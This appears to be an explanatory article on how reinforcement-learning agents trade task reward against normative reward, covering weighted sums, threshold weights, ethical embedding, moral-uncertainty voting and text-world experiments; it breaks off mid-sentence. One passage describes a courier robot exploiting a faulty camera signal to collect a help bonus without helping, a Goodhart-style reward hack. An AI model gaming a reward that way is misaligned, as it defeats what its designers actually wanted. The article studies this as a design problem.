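# Trade-offs between task reward and normative reward in reinforcement learning

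## An agent with two rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that usually measures only how well the agent does its job. A delivery robot, for example, might receive a reward for each parcel it delivers. Developers often also want the agent to follow norms, so that the robot avoids colliding with people and perhaps holds doors open for them. A common way to achieve this is to add a second reward, which is positive when the agent follows a norm or negative when it breaks one, and to train the agent on a mixture of the two.

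The task reward and the normative reward often favour the same behaviour, and then how they are combined hardly matters. The difficult cases are those where following the norm takes extra time or loses points. The agent's behaviour then depends on how its designers combined the rewards, how much it loses by complying in that environment, whether the normative reward measures what the designers wanted, and which reward is easier to learn.

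### A courier robot

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this process by five elements: the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

In this section's example, a courier robot carries one parcel from a mail room to an office four steps away. After its first step, it is beside a visitor who has dropped a stack of papers, which take two steps to pick up. A state consists of the robot's location, whether it still has the parcel, and how many papers are still on the floor. The actions are to move in one of four directions or to help. The process is Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state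 has to include anything from the past that matters. Every move succeeds, which keeps the arithmetic short. Delivering the parcel earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Its return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less: a reward received after n steps shrinks by a factor of γⁿ. Chance can enter through the environment or through the policy itself, so what the agent tries to maximise is the expected return,

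J(π) = E[γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …],

where π is the policy and rₙ is the reward received after n steps. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, like many textbooks, leave the reward for the first action undiscounted. That divides every return by γ and changes no comparison between policies.

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks past the visitor delivers after four steps and has a return of 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. A robot that stops to help delivers after six steps and has a return of 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31. Counting only the delivery reward, helping lowers the return by 1.25. This difference comes from discounting, since both policies would return 10 with γ = 1.

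### The second reward

The 10 points for delivery are a task reward, a signal that measures how well the agent does its assigned job. A normative reward is a second signal that rewards the agent for following a norm or penalizes it for violating one. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues illustrated the distinction with a robot in a post office in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021). The robot earns task reward for each form it stamps. It can also help customers, but this is not part of its job and earns no task reward.

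The simplest normative reward is a bonus, say 1 point when the courier has picked up the papers. It can also be a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) adds a reward function that punishes the agent for violating a set of norms, which are written as a logical theory so that a program can derive whether an action breaks one. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, subtract a flat 10 points per violation in Craftax, a survival game where one of their norms forbids killing cows and other harmless creatures. The agent can also compute the normative reward from the effects of its actions. The agents in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) assess the well-being of the agents around them, with attention to whoever is worst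 off, and add the resulting term F to the ordinary reward r, so that they learn from r′ = r + F.

With bonuses and penalties, designers must specify in advance which acts count. Al Nahian and colleagues avoided this by using a classifier's score, though the score is sometimes wrong. The classifier is a language model trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly. Given a sentence describing an action, it outputs one number for its confidence that the action is normative and another for its confidence that it is not. Its accuracy was up to 90% on the comic strip, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text.

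Designers could write one reward that covers everything, and for a robot with one parcel it would make little difference. Al Nahian and colleagues keep the signals apart so that whoever designs the task can concentrate on its metrics and leave values to a separate component, which can then be used in many tasks. For example, the comic-strip classifier needed no demonstrations of good conduct in a post office. Ghasemi and Crowley are concerned that a merged reward is hard to inspect because it hides the trade-offs inside it. The policy it favours also depends on how its parts happen to be scaled.

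Most training methods need one number to maximise, though, so the two signals usually meet again. The simplest combined objective is a weighted sum,

J = J_task + w·J_norm,

where J_task and J_norm are the expected returns from each reward taken separately and w is the weight on the norm. Since returns are themselves sums, paying the agent r_task + w·r_norm at every step comes to the same thing. Suppose the courier's bonus is 1 point, received after three steps, when the papers are off the floor:

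| Policy | Delivery after | J_task | J_norm | J at w = 1 | J at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past | 4 steps | 6.56 | 0 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Stop and help | 6 steps | 5.31 | 0.73 | 6.04 | 6.77 |

The weight alone determines which policy is better, and choosing it means deciding how much task reward would justify breaking the norm. The designers can report J_task and J_norm separately, but the agent trains only on their weighted sum. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether any such agent can avoid ultimately reducing its ethical guidance to a single number. They suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

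Designs of this kind are common. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews the literature on ethical behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents up to the start of 2024. It lists 22 papers that change the reward function, 8 that change the policy, and 13 that use multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps several rewards as separate quantities. It reports that in many cases the ethical signal was a reward alongside ordinary ones such as profit or efficiency. The 22 papers are about 35% or 46% of the review's total, which it gives as 62 in one place and 48 in another. A changed reward function may not contain two distinct signals, so 13 is probably the safer count of designs like the courier's.

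### When a norm costs something

By following the norm, an agent gives up task return equal to the best J_task any policy can achieve minus the best J_task a compliant policy can achieve. For the courier, this loss is 6.56 − 5.31 = 1.25.

Following a norm takes the courier robot time, and it can also use up an opportunity. If the robot has battery for one more trip and uses it to walk a lost visitor to the lift, the last parcel stays in the mail room, however quickly the robot moves. Some norms also forbid an act that earns reward. In Craftax a cow is easy food, and the agent that Singh and colleagues trained on the game score alone killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes, with an average score of 37.05. When they trained agents to bring these killings close to zero, the scores fell to between 30.9 and 31.9, or about 84% of the unconstrained agent's. Several quite different training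 methods produced scores in that narrow range, so Singh and colleagues interpret the gap as the score an agent must give up to comply in this environment. The agreement between methods makes that interpretation hard to dispute.

Other norms can be followed without losing any task reward. If the courier can flash a polite light at the visitor while rolling past, it loses no steps, so any positive weight on the norm makes the polite policy better and there is no trade-off to study. Singh and colleagues unintentionally created a similar case with a norm called Proportional Force, which forbids killing hostile creatures more than five tiles away. They intended it as a dilemma in which violating the norm would earn a higher score, but the unconstrained agent violated it in only about 1.4 of every 100,000 steps. A penalty can change almost nothing there, and an agent's compliance with such a norm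 is no evidence of what it would do if complying reduced its task reward.

### Goodhart's law

The courier gets its bonus when the papers are off the floor, which is exactly what its designers want. Few real rewards match their designers' aims so exactly. A proxy is a measurable reward that stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not any reward measures it. A classifier's confidence that a sentence sounds like Gallant is a proxy for good conduct. Task rewards are often proxies too, as when the number of stamped forms stands in for a well-run post office.

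The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure a bank had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England at the time, called the British experience after 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He wrote the paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to it. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is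 the wording most people know.

This is too strong as a general claim, since students who work for better marks usually do learn something. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, point to recent formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm. For an agent with two rewards, the relevant kind of Goodhart failure is the harmful case, in which further optimisation of a proxy reduces the true objective. A courier that walks past the visitor because its designers gave more weight to prompt delivery than to help is instead making an ordinary trade-off between two goods, according to the weights they chose.

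### Why the robot might walk past

Suppose the designers train the courier on the combined objective and afterwards find the papers still on the floor. The weight on the normative reward, w, may be too low. At w = 1, helping is worth 6.04 and walking past is worth 6.56, so the signal and the training both worked, and the robot learned the best policy for its objective. Raising w to 2 makes helping worth more than walking past.

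The signal may also be wrong. Suppose a camera meant to detect help gives the 1 point as soon as the robot reaches for the papers, one step into the job. The robot can then collect the point, leave, and deliver the parcel after five steps, for a combined return of 5.90 + 1.62 = 7.52 at w = 2. A robot that finishes the job gets the same bonus but delivers later, for a return of 6.93. The gap of 0.59 is the same at every weight, so no increase in w will get the papers picked up. The outcome is also worse than with no normative reward, since the parcel arrives a step later and the visitor is no better off. If the robot had first learned to help properly and further training then taught it to leave early, this would be a Goodhart failure, because its combined return would have risen while the thing its designers cared about got worse.

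The third possibility is that training never reached the best policy. Even if the signal is correct and the weight is 2, which makes helping best at 6.77, a robot that settled early on walking past can discover this only by trying other actions. If it picks one of its five actions at random on one step in ten, it completes two helping steps in a row about once in 2,500 trips. It may well stop learning before the bonus has any effect.

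All three robots leave papers on the floor, but only the first needs a higher weight. Designers can tell the three apart by writing a compliant policy by hand and computing its combined return. If that return is higher than the trained agent's, training has missed a better policy, and one such example is enough to show this. If it is lower, the designers can correct the signal and recompute both returns. If the compliant policy now has the higher return, the signal was at fault. If its return is still lower, the weight is too low. A real agent may have more than one of these problems.

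Al Nahian and colleagues found something like each of these problems in their experiments. In their simulated post office, two of the trained agents helped almost nobody, probably because the normative reward did not make up for the task reward they lost by helping. In a scenario about a superhero and a bank robbery, the classifier marked some descriptions of good actions as bad, and one agent took the peaceful route only part of the time. They also tried a variant that fed the classifier's output into the training loss, and those agents generally struggled to converge. This is at least a training failure, though it differs from converging on a policy of not helping.

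## How a weighted sum puts a price on a norm

The courier robot does best to walk past the visitor when w = 1 and to stop and help when w = 2, so its best policy changes at some weight in between. Let A be the policy that ignores the norm and B the policy that follows it. Under the weighted sum, B is better when

J_task(B) + w·J_norm(B) > J_task(A) + w·J_norm(A).

Collecting the terms in w gives

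w > [J_task(A) − J_task(B)] / [J_norm(B) − J_norm(A)].

The right-hand side is the threshold weight, above which the norm-following policy is better. The numerator is the task return the agent loses by following the norm, and the denominator is the normative return it gains. For the courier, the threshold is 1.25 / 0.73 = 1.71.

The weight therefore sets how much task return the agent will give up for each point of normative return. At w = 2 the limit is 2 points, and if breaking the norm earns more than that, it is the better policy. The same thing happens in much larger environments. Singh and colleagues estimated that killing one more harmless creature in Craftax was worth about 2.5 points of game score. In one set of runs they multiplied their 10-point penalty by weights from 0.1 to 10. At 0.1 the penalty was only 1 point, less than the estimated gain from a killing, and the agent still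 killed in 76% of episodes.

### One violation or a detour

Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 10 points by two routes. The short route takes four steps and breaks a norm on the second, for a normative reward of −1. The clean route takes six steps and breaks no norm. With γ = 0.9, the task returns are 6.56 for the short route and 5.31 for the clean one, the same as in the courier example, and the normative returns are −0.81 and 0. The first row of the table shows the resulting threshold, and each of the other rows changes one part of the example.

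| Discount factor | Clean route | Task return lost | Normative return gained | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 | 6 steps | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.195 |
| 0.9 | 14 steps | 4.27 | 0.81 | 5.28 |

With γ = 0.99, two extra steps take 2% off the value of the goal instead of 19%, and the discounted penalty on step two gets slightly larger, so the threshold falls to about an eighth of what it was. Lengthening the clean route to 14 steps at γ = 0.9 does not change the penalty, but the ten extra steps take 65% off the goal's value, and the threshold more than triples from its original level. An agent with w = 2 would take the clean route in the first two cases and break the norm in the third, although the norm, the penalty and the goal are the same throughout.

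For a detour of k extra steps, the threshold in this example is 10γ²(1 − γᵏ). It cannot exceed 10γ², which is 8.1 at γ = 0.9, however long the detour. Above that weight, the short route has a negative combined return, so an agent with no clean route would do better to stay where it is. Lowering γ raises the threshold only up to a point. For the two-step detour, the threshold peaks at 2.5 when γ is about 0.71 and falls at lower values, because a goal four steps away is then worth little by either route.

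The threshold also depends on when the violation occurs. If it came on the last step of the short route instead of the second, discounting would shrink the penalty to 0.66 and the threshold would rise from 1.54 to 1.90. A designer who wants late violations to count as much as early ones has to account for discounting when setting the penalty.

### Corners and compromises

Most environments offer far more than two policies, and a weighted sum can't select all of them. The reason is easiest to see with the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state:

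d(s, a) = Σₙ γⁿ · P(the agent takes action a in state s on step n).

On the short route at γ = 0.9, the norm-breaking move has an occupancy of 0.81, the final move has 0.66, and a move the agent never makes has 0. The expected return is each occupancy times the reward for that action in that state, added up:

J = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a).

The task return and the normative return are both linear in the same occupancies, but they use different rewards. If one policy's occupancies are halfway between those of two other policies, each of its returns is also halfway between the corresponding returns of those policies.

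An agent can always reach such a halfway point by tossing a fair coin at the start of each episode and following one policy on heads and the other on tails. With a biased coin, it can reach any other point between the two. So if we plot every policy by its two expected returns, the straight line between any two achievable points is also achievable, which makes the set of achievable points convex. With finitely many states and actions, this set is a polygon, and policies that use no randomness reach all its corners. The polygon is the convex hull of those policies' points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The frontier is the part of its edge where neither return can rise without lowering the other.

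All points with the same value of J_task + w·J_norm lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding the line outward until it touches the polygon only at a corner, or along a whole edge if w equals the threshold between two neighbouring corners. As the designers raise w, the best policy stays the same until w passes a threshold, then jumps to the neighbouring corner.

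A small change in the weight w can cause a large jump in behaviour. Suppose three policies have task and normative returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Their combined returns are 10, 4 + 4w and 10w. The second policy, a compromise, beats the first only when w is above 1.5 and beats the third only when w is below 0.67, so it is never the best of the three. At w = 0.99 the best policy ignores the norm completely, and at w = 1.01 it ignores the task. The agent has found the best policy both times, though designers might mistake the jump for unstable training. If the compromise had returns of (6, 6) instead, it would be the best policy for every weight between 0.67 and 1.5, because its returns would lie above the straight line between those of the two extreme policies.

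Choosing between the two extreme policies by coin toss gives (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) in both rewards. If only averages matter, the designers lose nothing when the weighted sum does not select the compromise. But no single episode yields (5, 5). If the norm is to let pedestrians cross, a robot that does so only on heads violates it whenever the coin lands tails, and the people it nearly hits on those days do not benefit from its good conduct on the others. Under the (4, 4) policy, the robot might give way to most people every day and arrive late.

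Whether averaging is acceptable depends on the norm. Singh and colleagues accept it for something like a power budget, where low use in one episode makes up for high use in another, but reject it for harm to a creature. They also show that averages can hide differences between agents. Two of their agents had nearly the same mean score (34.3 and 34.2) and nearly the same mean rate of killing, but the agent trained to limit its average killed more than one creature in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for the agent trained on each episode's total. The gap is small, but comparing mean scores and mean killings could not have revealed it, because a policy trained on a weighted sum can also achieve any such pair of means.

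### A weight that guarantees compliance

Designers who want the agent always to follow the norm can calculate a sufficient weight instead of guessing one. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, call this ethical embedding. They divide the normative reward into penalties for breaking norms and bonuses for praiseworthy acts. They define an ethical policy as one that gets the highest achievable return on both parts, and an ethical-optimal policy as one with the highest task return among the ethical policies. They prove that if an ethical policy exists, some weight makes every optimal policy for the weighted sum ethical-optimal.

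The proof uses the threshold weight. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies without randomness. Each one that falls short on the norm has its own threshold, above which an ethical policy beats it, and a weight larger than all these thresholds eliminates every one. The policies that remain have equal normative returns, so the task return decides between them. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, write the weight out:

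w = max [V_task(ρ, s) − V_task(π, s)] / [V_norm(π, s) − V_norm(ρ, s)] + ε.

Here V(π, s) is the expected return of policy π from state s onward, π is a policy with the best normative return, and ε is any small positive number. The maximum is over all states s and all policies ρ with a lower normative return. The designers find the state and the violation where the agent gains the most task return per unit of normative return it loses, and set the weight on normative return just above that ratio.

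Checking every policy is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The 2021 algorithm instead computes the corners of the convex hull with a planning method that stores a set of return pairs for each state, instead of the single best value that ordinary planning stores. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) show that only the corners with the highest and second-highest normative returns are needed to find the smallest sufficient weight. As the weight rises, the combined return of the highest corner overtakes that of the second-highest last, so the smallest sufficient weight lies just above the point where the two are equal.

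Their example is the Public Civility Game, in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. In the 2021 version the agent earns 20 points at its destination and loses 1 on every other step. The normative reward is −10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and +10 for putting it in a bin. The hull has three corners:

| Policy | Task return | Normative return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
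| Clear the path without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The two switching points are again thresholds, at 2.40 / 10 = 0.24 and 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.7. Ignoring the middle policy and comparing only the worst behaviour with the best would give a single threshold of 4.08 / 12.4 = 0.33. A designer who relied on this and chose a weight of 0.4 would get an agent that hits nobody but never uses the bin. With the weight at 0.71, an agent trained with Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, learned to use the bin.

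The guarantee applies to the best policy for the combined reward, so it helps only if training finds that policy. Q-learning will find it in a small grid, given enough practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that other training methods will. An ethical policy must also exist, meaning a single policy that both collects the most bonuses and avoids the most penalties. If the agent can rescue one person only by knocking over another, there may be no such policy, in which case the theorem does not apply. The 2022 paper excludes contradictory norms for this reason.

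The biggest assumption is that the normative reward is right. Ethical embedding takes that reward as given and computes only its weight, so it would not correct the error if a faulty camera caused the courier to be rewarded too early.

The 2023 paper extends the method to several norms in order of priority, and finds the smallest sufficient weights by linear programming, a technique for optimising under linear inequalities. Its example is a simulated car that has to reach a destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort above arrival. Of the 14 policies on the hull, the one that respects this order never violates either norm and has a task return of 6, against 10 for a policy optimised only for arrival. The sufficient weights are 1 for arrival and 0.75 and 0.55 for the two norms. These weights depend on how large the penalties are and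 how much task return the car loses by avoiding them. They don't measure importance, since both norms outrank arrival but have smaller weights.

Computing the hull is slow. In a synthetic grid world with seven positions along each dimension, the algorithm took about 6 seconds with four objectives and almost five hours with seven, when the grid had some 820,000 states. Nearly all of that time was spent computing the hull. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent version, which still combines multi-objective learning with linear programming, and reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values.

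Some researchers object to giving norms a numerical weight at all. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) argues that teaching ethics through numerical rewards fits most naturally with consequentialism, which judges acts only by their outcomes. Dargasz proposes an agent that infers its obligations from the facts of its situation. If it is delivering a parcel and sees someone in the water, it infers a duty to rescue them and puts the delivery aside. Ethical embedding reduces the practical difference, because above the threshold weight, nothing the agent could gain in that environment makes a violation worthwhile. But the threshold depends on the environment. A weight of 1.6 is enough when the route that follows the norm takes six steps, but if roadworks lengthen that route to 14 steps, the same agent, retrained with the same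 weight, will break the norm.

### The problem of units

A weight of 0.7 can't be interpreted without knowing the scales of the two rewards. Multiplying the normative reward by 10 cuts the threshold to a tenth of its value, while multiplying the task reward by 10 raises it tenfold. In the detour example, scoring the goal as 100 points instead of 10 moves the threshold from 1.54 to 15.4, so an agent that took the clean route at w = 2 now does better to break the norm. Multiplying both rewards by the same number doesn't change the threshold, but adding a constant to a reward can, because an agent on a longer route collects that constant more often.

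The Public Civility Game shows how easily this can lead to mistakes. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a slightly different version of the game, with normative rewards of size 1 instead of 10. The smallest sufficient weight was then 7 instead of 0.7, and they derived a working weight of 7.1. But the paper's description of the training run gives the weight as 0.71 and the agent's normative return as 2.4, which are the figures for rewards of size 10. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the agent did learn to use the bin. But with rewards of size 1, any weight below 5.2 makes throwing the rubbish at the other agent the best policy, so anyone who used 0.71 in the new version would train an agent to do that.

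Careful bookkeeping prevents mistakes like this one, but designers who want the agent to trade deliveries against safety still have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. Ethical embedding avoids that decision by weighting the norm so heavily that breaking it is never the agent's best choice, whatever the units.

### Letting the rewards vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) try to do without an exchange rate. Their agent's designers are unsure which moral theory is right, so they give each theory a credence, the probability that it is right. Each theory also has its own reward function. Simply adding up the rewards, weighted by credence, would make the result depend on each theory's units. If one theory scores outcomes in "utils" and another in millionths of a util, the second counts a million times too much.

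Ecoffet and Lehman propose instead that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, and suggest the same idea could help wherever designers find linear weights hard to set. For a courier, the credences would be the shares of influence its designers want the task and the norm to have.

In Ecoffet and Lehman's first method, Nash voting, each theory becomes a separate learner with an equal budget of votes to use for or against actions during an episode. The agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted vote. Units no longer matter, but the learners vote tactically. Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method on grid versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. When there was only one decision to make, each learner used its whole budget on the action it preferred, so the theory with the higher credence won no matter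 how many people were on the track. When they added an option that was second-best for both theories, the agent almost never chose it. Training was also often unstable.

Their second method, variance voting, takes the votes directly from each theory's estimates of future reward. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the agent chooses the action a with the largest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ.

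Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward that theory i expects after action a in state s. μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely Qᵢ typically varies between actions in the states the agent visits. Multiplying a theory's rewards by 1,000 multiplies both the top and the bottom of its fraction by 1,000, so its vote stays the same, which solves the problem of units. In the trolley experiments, this normalization also made the agent respond to the number of people at risk and sometimes choose the compromise.

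Once the σᵢ have settled, however, variance voting is a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ. It could choose the compromise in the trolley problem because that option lay above the line between the two extremes, but it would never choose (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10), because (4, 4) lies below that line. The designers also have to pick the credences. A norm that the agent must never break needs more than a proportional share of influence.

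Options that neither theory favours can also change the outcome. Suppose the trolley is heading for ten people and the agent can divert it towards one. Utilitarianism, which here counts everyone harmed, favours diverting it. The rival theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it favours doing nothing. If this is the agent's only decision, variance voting diverts the trolley whenever the credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Suppose the agent may also face a "doomsday" button, which Ecoffet and Lehman score at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for its rival. Neither theory favours pressing it. But it widens the range of the utilitarian scores far more than the rival's, so σ grows and the utilitarian vote on the original choice shrinks. The agent now diverts the trolley only when the credence in utilitarianism is above 77%.

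Some flaw of this sort is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless a single voter decides everything. The designers could delete the button in this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that fix to more complicated cases.

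## Three environments that make norms cheap or costly

In 2021 Al Nahian and colleagues tested how agents behave when the environment changes how much following a norm interferes with the task. They built three small text worlds, each with a different conflict between task and norm, and trained the same four agents in all of them. The normative signal came from the comic-strip classifier that Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues had developed for *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019). They had suggested in that paper that the classifier could guide an agent's behaviour but hadn't tried it.

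### Free norms, detours and forfeited opportunities

The worlds run in TextWorld, a framework for building text games. At each step the agent receives a description of the room it is in and a list of the commands it can use there. It can recognise a situation from the room's name and contents, so it doesn't have to learn to read.

In Playground World, the agent is on a sports team getting ready for a game. It has to collect its gear, put it on, join a team meeting and go out to the playground. Joining the meeting earns a large task reward, and the other steps earn small ones. The agent can also help, interrupt or make fun of its teammates. These actions don't change its task reward, so following a norm only causes the slight delay that comes with any extra action.

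In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It first has to get information from an informant, either by doing them a favour and asking or by beating them. It can then persuade the robbers to surrender or shoot them. Each half of the job earns the same small reward whichever method the agent uses. The violent route is shorter, so the agent has to take a detour to follow the norm.

Clerk World is the simulated post office, with ten forms lying around it. The agent earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing the job. It can also use the commands "aid" and "ask" on the customers and a coworker. Each time it does, a randomly chosen form stops giving a reward, though the agent can still stamp it. Following the norm therefore gives up a chance to earn reward.

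The discount factor γ affects detours and forfeited opportunities differently. A detour only delays reward, so at γ = 1 it doesn't reduce the return. Losing one of ten equally valuable forms still reduces the stamping reward by a tenth. A designer can reduce the loss from detours by raising γ, but this doesn't bring back the reward for a forfeited form.

Whether an act interferes with an agent's task can also depend on when the agent does it. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) describe a rescue vehicle controlled by a planning program, without reinforcement learning. The vehicle has orders to reach a victim called John before a deadline. If it turns aside to rescue a second victim, Sheila, it misses the deadline and fails its task. Once John is aboard, it can rescue a third victim, Max, without affecting the task.

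The environment also has a norm against driving through hazard zones. The route around them is longer, but hazards slow the vehicle down, and the longer route gets it to John in time. Distance alone would therefore overstate how much this norm interferes with the task.

### Scoring actions with a comic strip

A bare command such as "stamp" gives the classifier little information, so Al Nahian and colleagues recruited 50 people online to write sentences describing how someone in the agent's role would carry out each action. Their example for "eat carrot" was "He ate the carrot but it was gross." They kept three sentences per action, and at every step the program randomly picks one for the classifier to score.

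In the formulas below, L_norm and L_non are the classifier's scores for normative and non-normative. Both are logits, raw scores that can be positive or negative, before conversion to probabilities.

*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) later presented a cleaned-up collection of 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. The corpus replaces the two boys' names with pronouns, so a model can't use the names to tell good conduct from bad. A BERT language model trained on 832 of the sentences labelled 94% of the other 555 correctly. An ordinary sentiment classifier scored only 62%, so the task requires more than detecting cheerful wording. Sentences that mix good and bad conduct, such as one in which a boy admits breaking his father's camera and apologises, remained hard to classify.

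The classifier's high accuracy on the comics is weak evidence that it judges bank robberies accurately, because the comics don't cover them. The 2021 team didn't train the classifier further for any of the three worlds. They designed Playground World to be closest to the comics.

### Three ways to use the scores

All four agents use a method called advantage actor-critic, which trains two neural networks. The actor gives each available action a logit L(a), and the agent chooses at random with probabilities proportional to e^L(a). The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the estimate. The baseline agent learns from the task reward alone, and the other three use the classifier as follows:

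| Agent | What changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| GG-pos | the reward | r = r_task · L_norm |
| GG-mix | the reward | r = r_task · (L_norm − L_non) |
| GG-shaped | the actor's logits | L′(a) = L(a) · (L_norm(a) − L_non(a)) |

GG-pos increases the reward for a rewarded action when the action's description sounds normative. GG-mix also counts evidence that the description is non-normative. If the normative and non-normative scores are equal, the action receives no reward, and if the non-normative score, L_non, is larger, a task reward becomes a penalty. GG-shaped uses a form of policy shaping, in which a second signal changes the probabilities of an agent's actions instead of its reward. It does this by changing the logits before the agent chooses an action.

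Al Nahian and colleagues write that policy shaping balances the task and normative rewards better than techniques such as summing them, but the published formulas suggest that no agent in their experiments added the two rewards together.

### What the agents learned

They trained each agent five times in each world and averaged the results. Training lasted 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World. To compare behaviour, they divided the number of normative actions by the total number of normative and task actions. In Superhero World, they compared normative actions with violations instead.

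In Playground World, every agent reached the maximum task score. The baseline learned to skip the optional actions, while about 40% of the actions that GG-pos and GG-shaped took were normative.

Every agent also reached the maximum score in Superhero World, since both routes earn the same points. The baseline favoured the violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. GG-shaped took peaceful actions more than half the time, but not consistently.

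The agents differed most clearly in Clerk World. The baseline earned the highest task score and learned not to help. GG-pos and GG-mix also helped almost nobody. GG-shaped was two to six times as normative as the others throughout training but earned about 40% of the maximum observed task score. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that policy shaping handles complicated trade-offs better.

### Why no score could make helping pay

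The published formulas imply that GG-pos and GG-mix didn't help because helping earned them no normative reward at all, rather than one too small to make up for the lost forms. Both formulas multiply the task reward by the classifier's score, and the task reward for "aid" is zero, so the product is zero whatever the score.

Suppose a form is worth 1 point, and the classifier's L_norm is 2 for stamping and 3 for giving aid. With a weighted sum, each act of aid would add 3w and lose 1 point, so it would increase the total reward at any weight w above 1/3. Under GG-pos, the same act adds 0 × 3 = 0 and loses 1 × 2 = 2. If the designers multiply the classifier's output by 10, aid still adds nothing and the loss grows to 20. No weight can make aid increase the total reward, and a perfect classifier wouldn't help either. As long as stamping has a positive score, ignoring the customers is the best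 policy for this reward, so an agent that learns to ignore them is not a training failure.

The same multiplication can work in Superhero World because a peaceful act can itself earn task reward. The reward arrives when the agent completes half of the job, and the action that completes it may be peaceful or violent. If the peaceful way takes k more steps and both scores are positive, GG-pos does better to take it when

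L_norm(peaceful) / L_norm(violent) > 1/γᵏ.

At γ = 0.9, a peaceful ending that takes two extra steps needs a score at least 1.23 times as high as the violent one. Only the action that earns the reward counts, so a favour to the informant along the way earns nothing directly.

The result from Playground World is harder to explain, because the printed formula can't account for it. Helping a teammate has no task reward there, so the formula gives GG-pos no more incentive to help than the baseline has. Yet GG-pos took normative actions about 40% of the time. The random choice of sentences makes its rewards noisy, which may have left its behaviour less settled. The code may also differ from the printed formula, since the paper at one point describes the normative reward as "added to the environmental loss".

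### When a kind act becomes less likely

GG-shaped avoids the problem of multiplying by zero reward, but its formula can reverse the intended effect. Suppose the actor gives "help" and "insult" a logit of 1 each, so each has a probability of 50%. If the classifier's difference, L_norm − L_non, is 2 for helping and −2 for insulting, the new logits are 2 and −2, and the probability of helping rises to 98%.

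Now suppose both original logits are −1. The probabilities are still 50% each, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. But the new logits are −2 for helping and 2 for insulting, so the agent insults people 98% of the time, even though the original policy and the classifier's scores are the same in both cases. This follows from the published formula, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened in training.

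The standard version of policy shaping doesn't have this flaw. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, use it to combine an agent's own preferences with advice:

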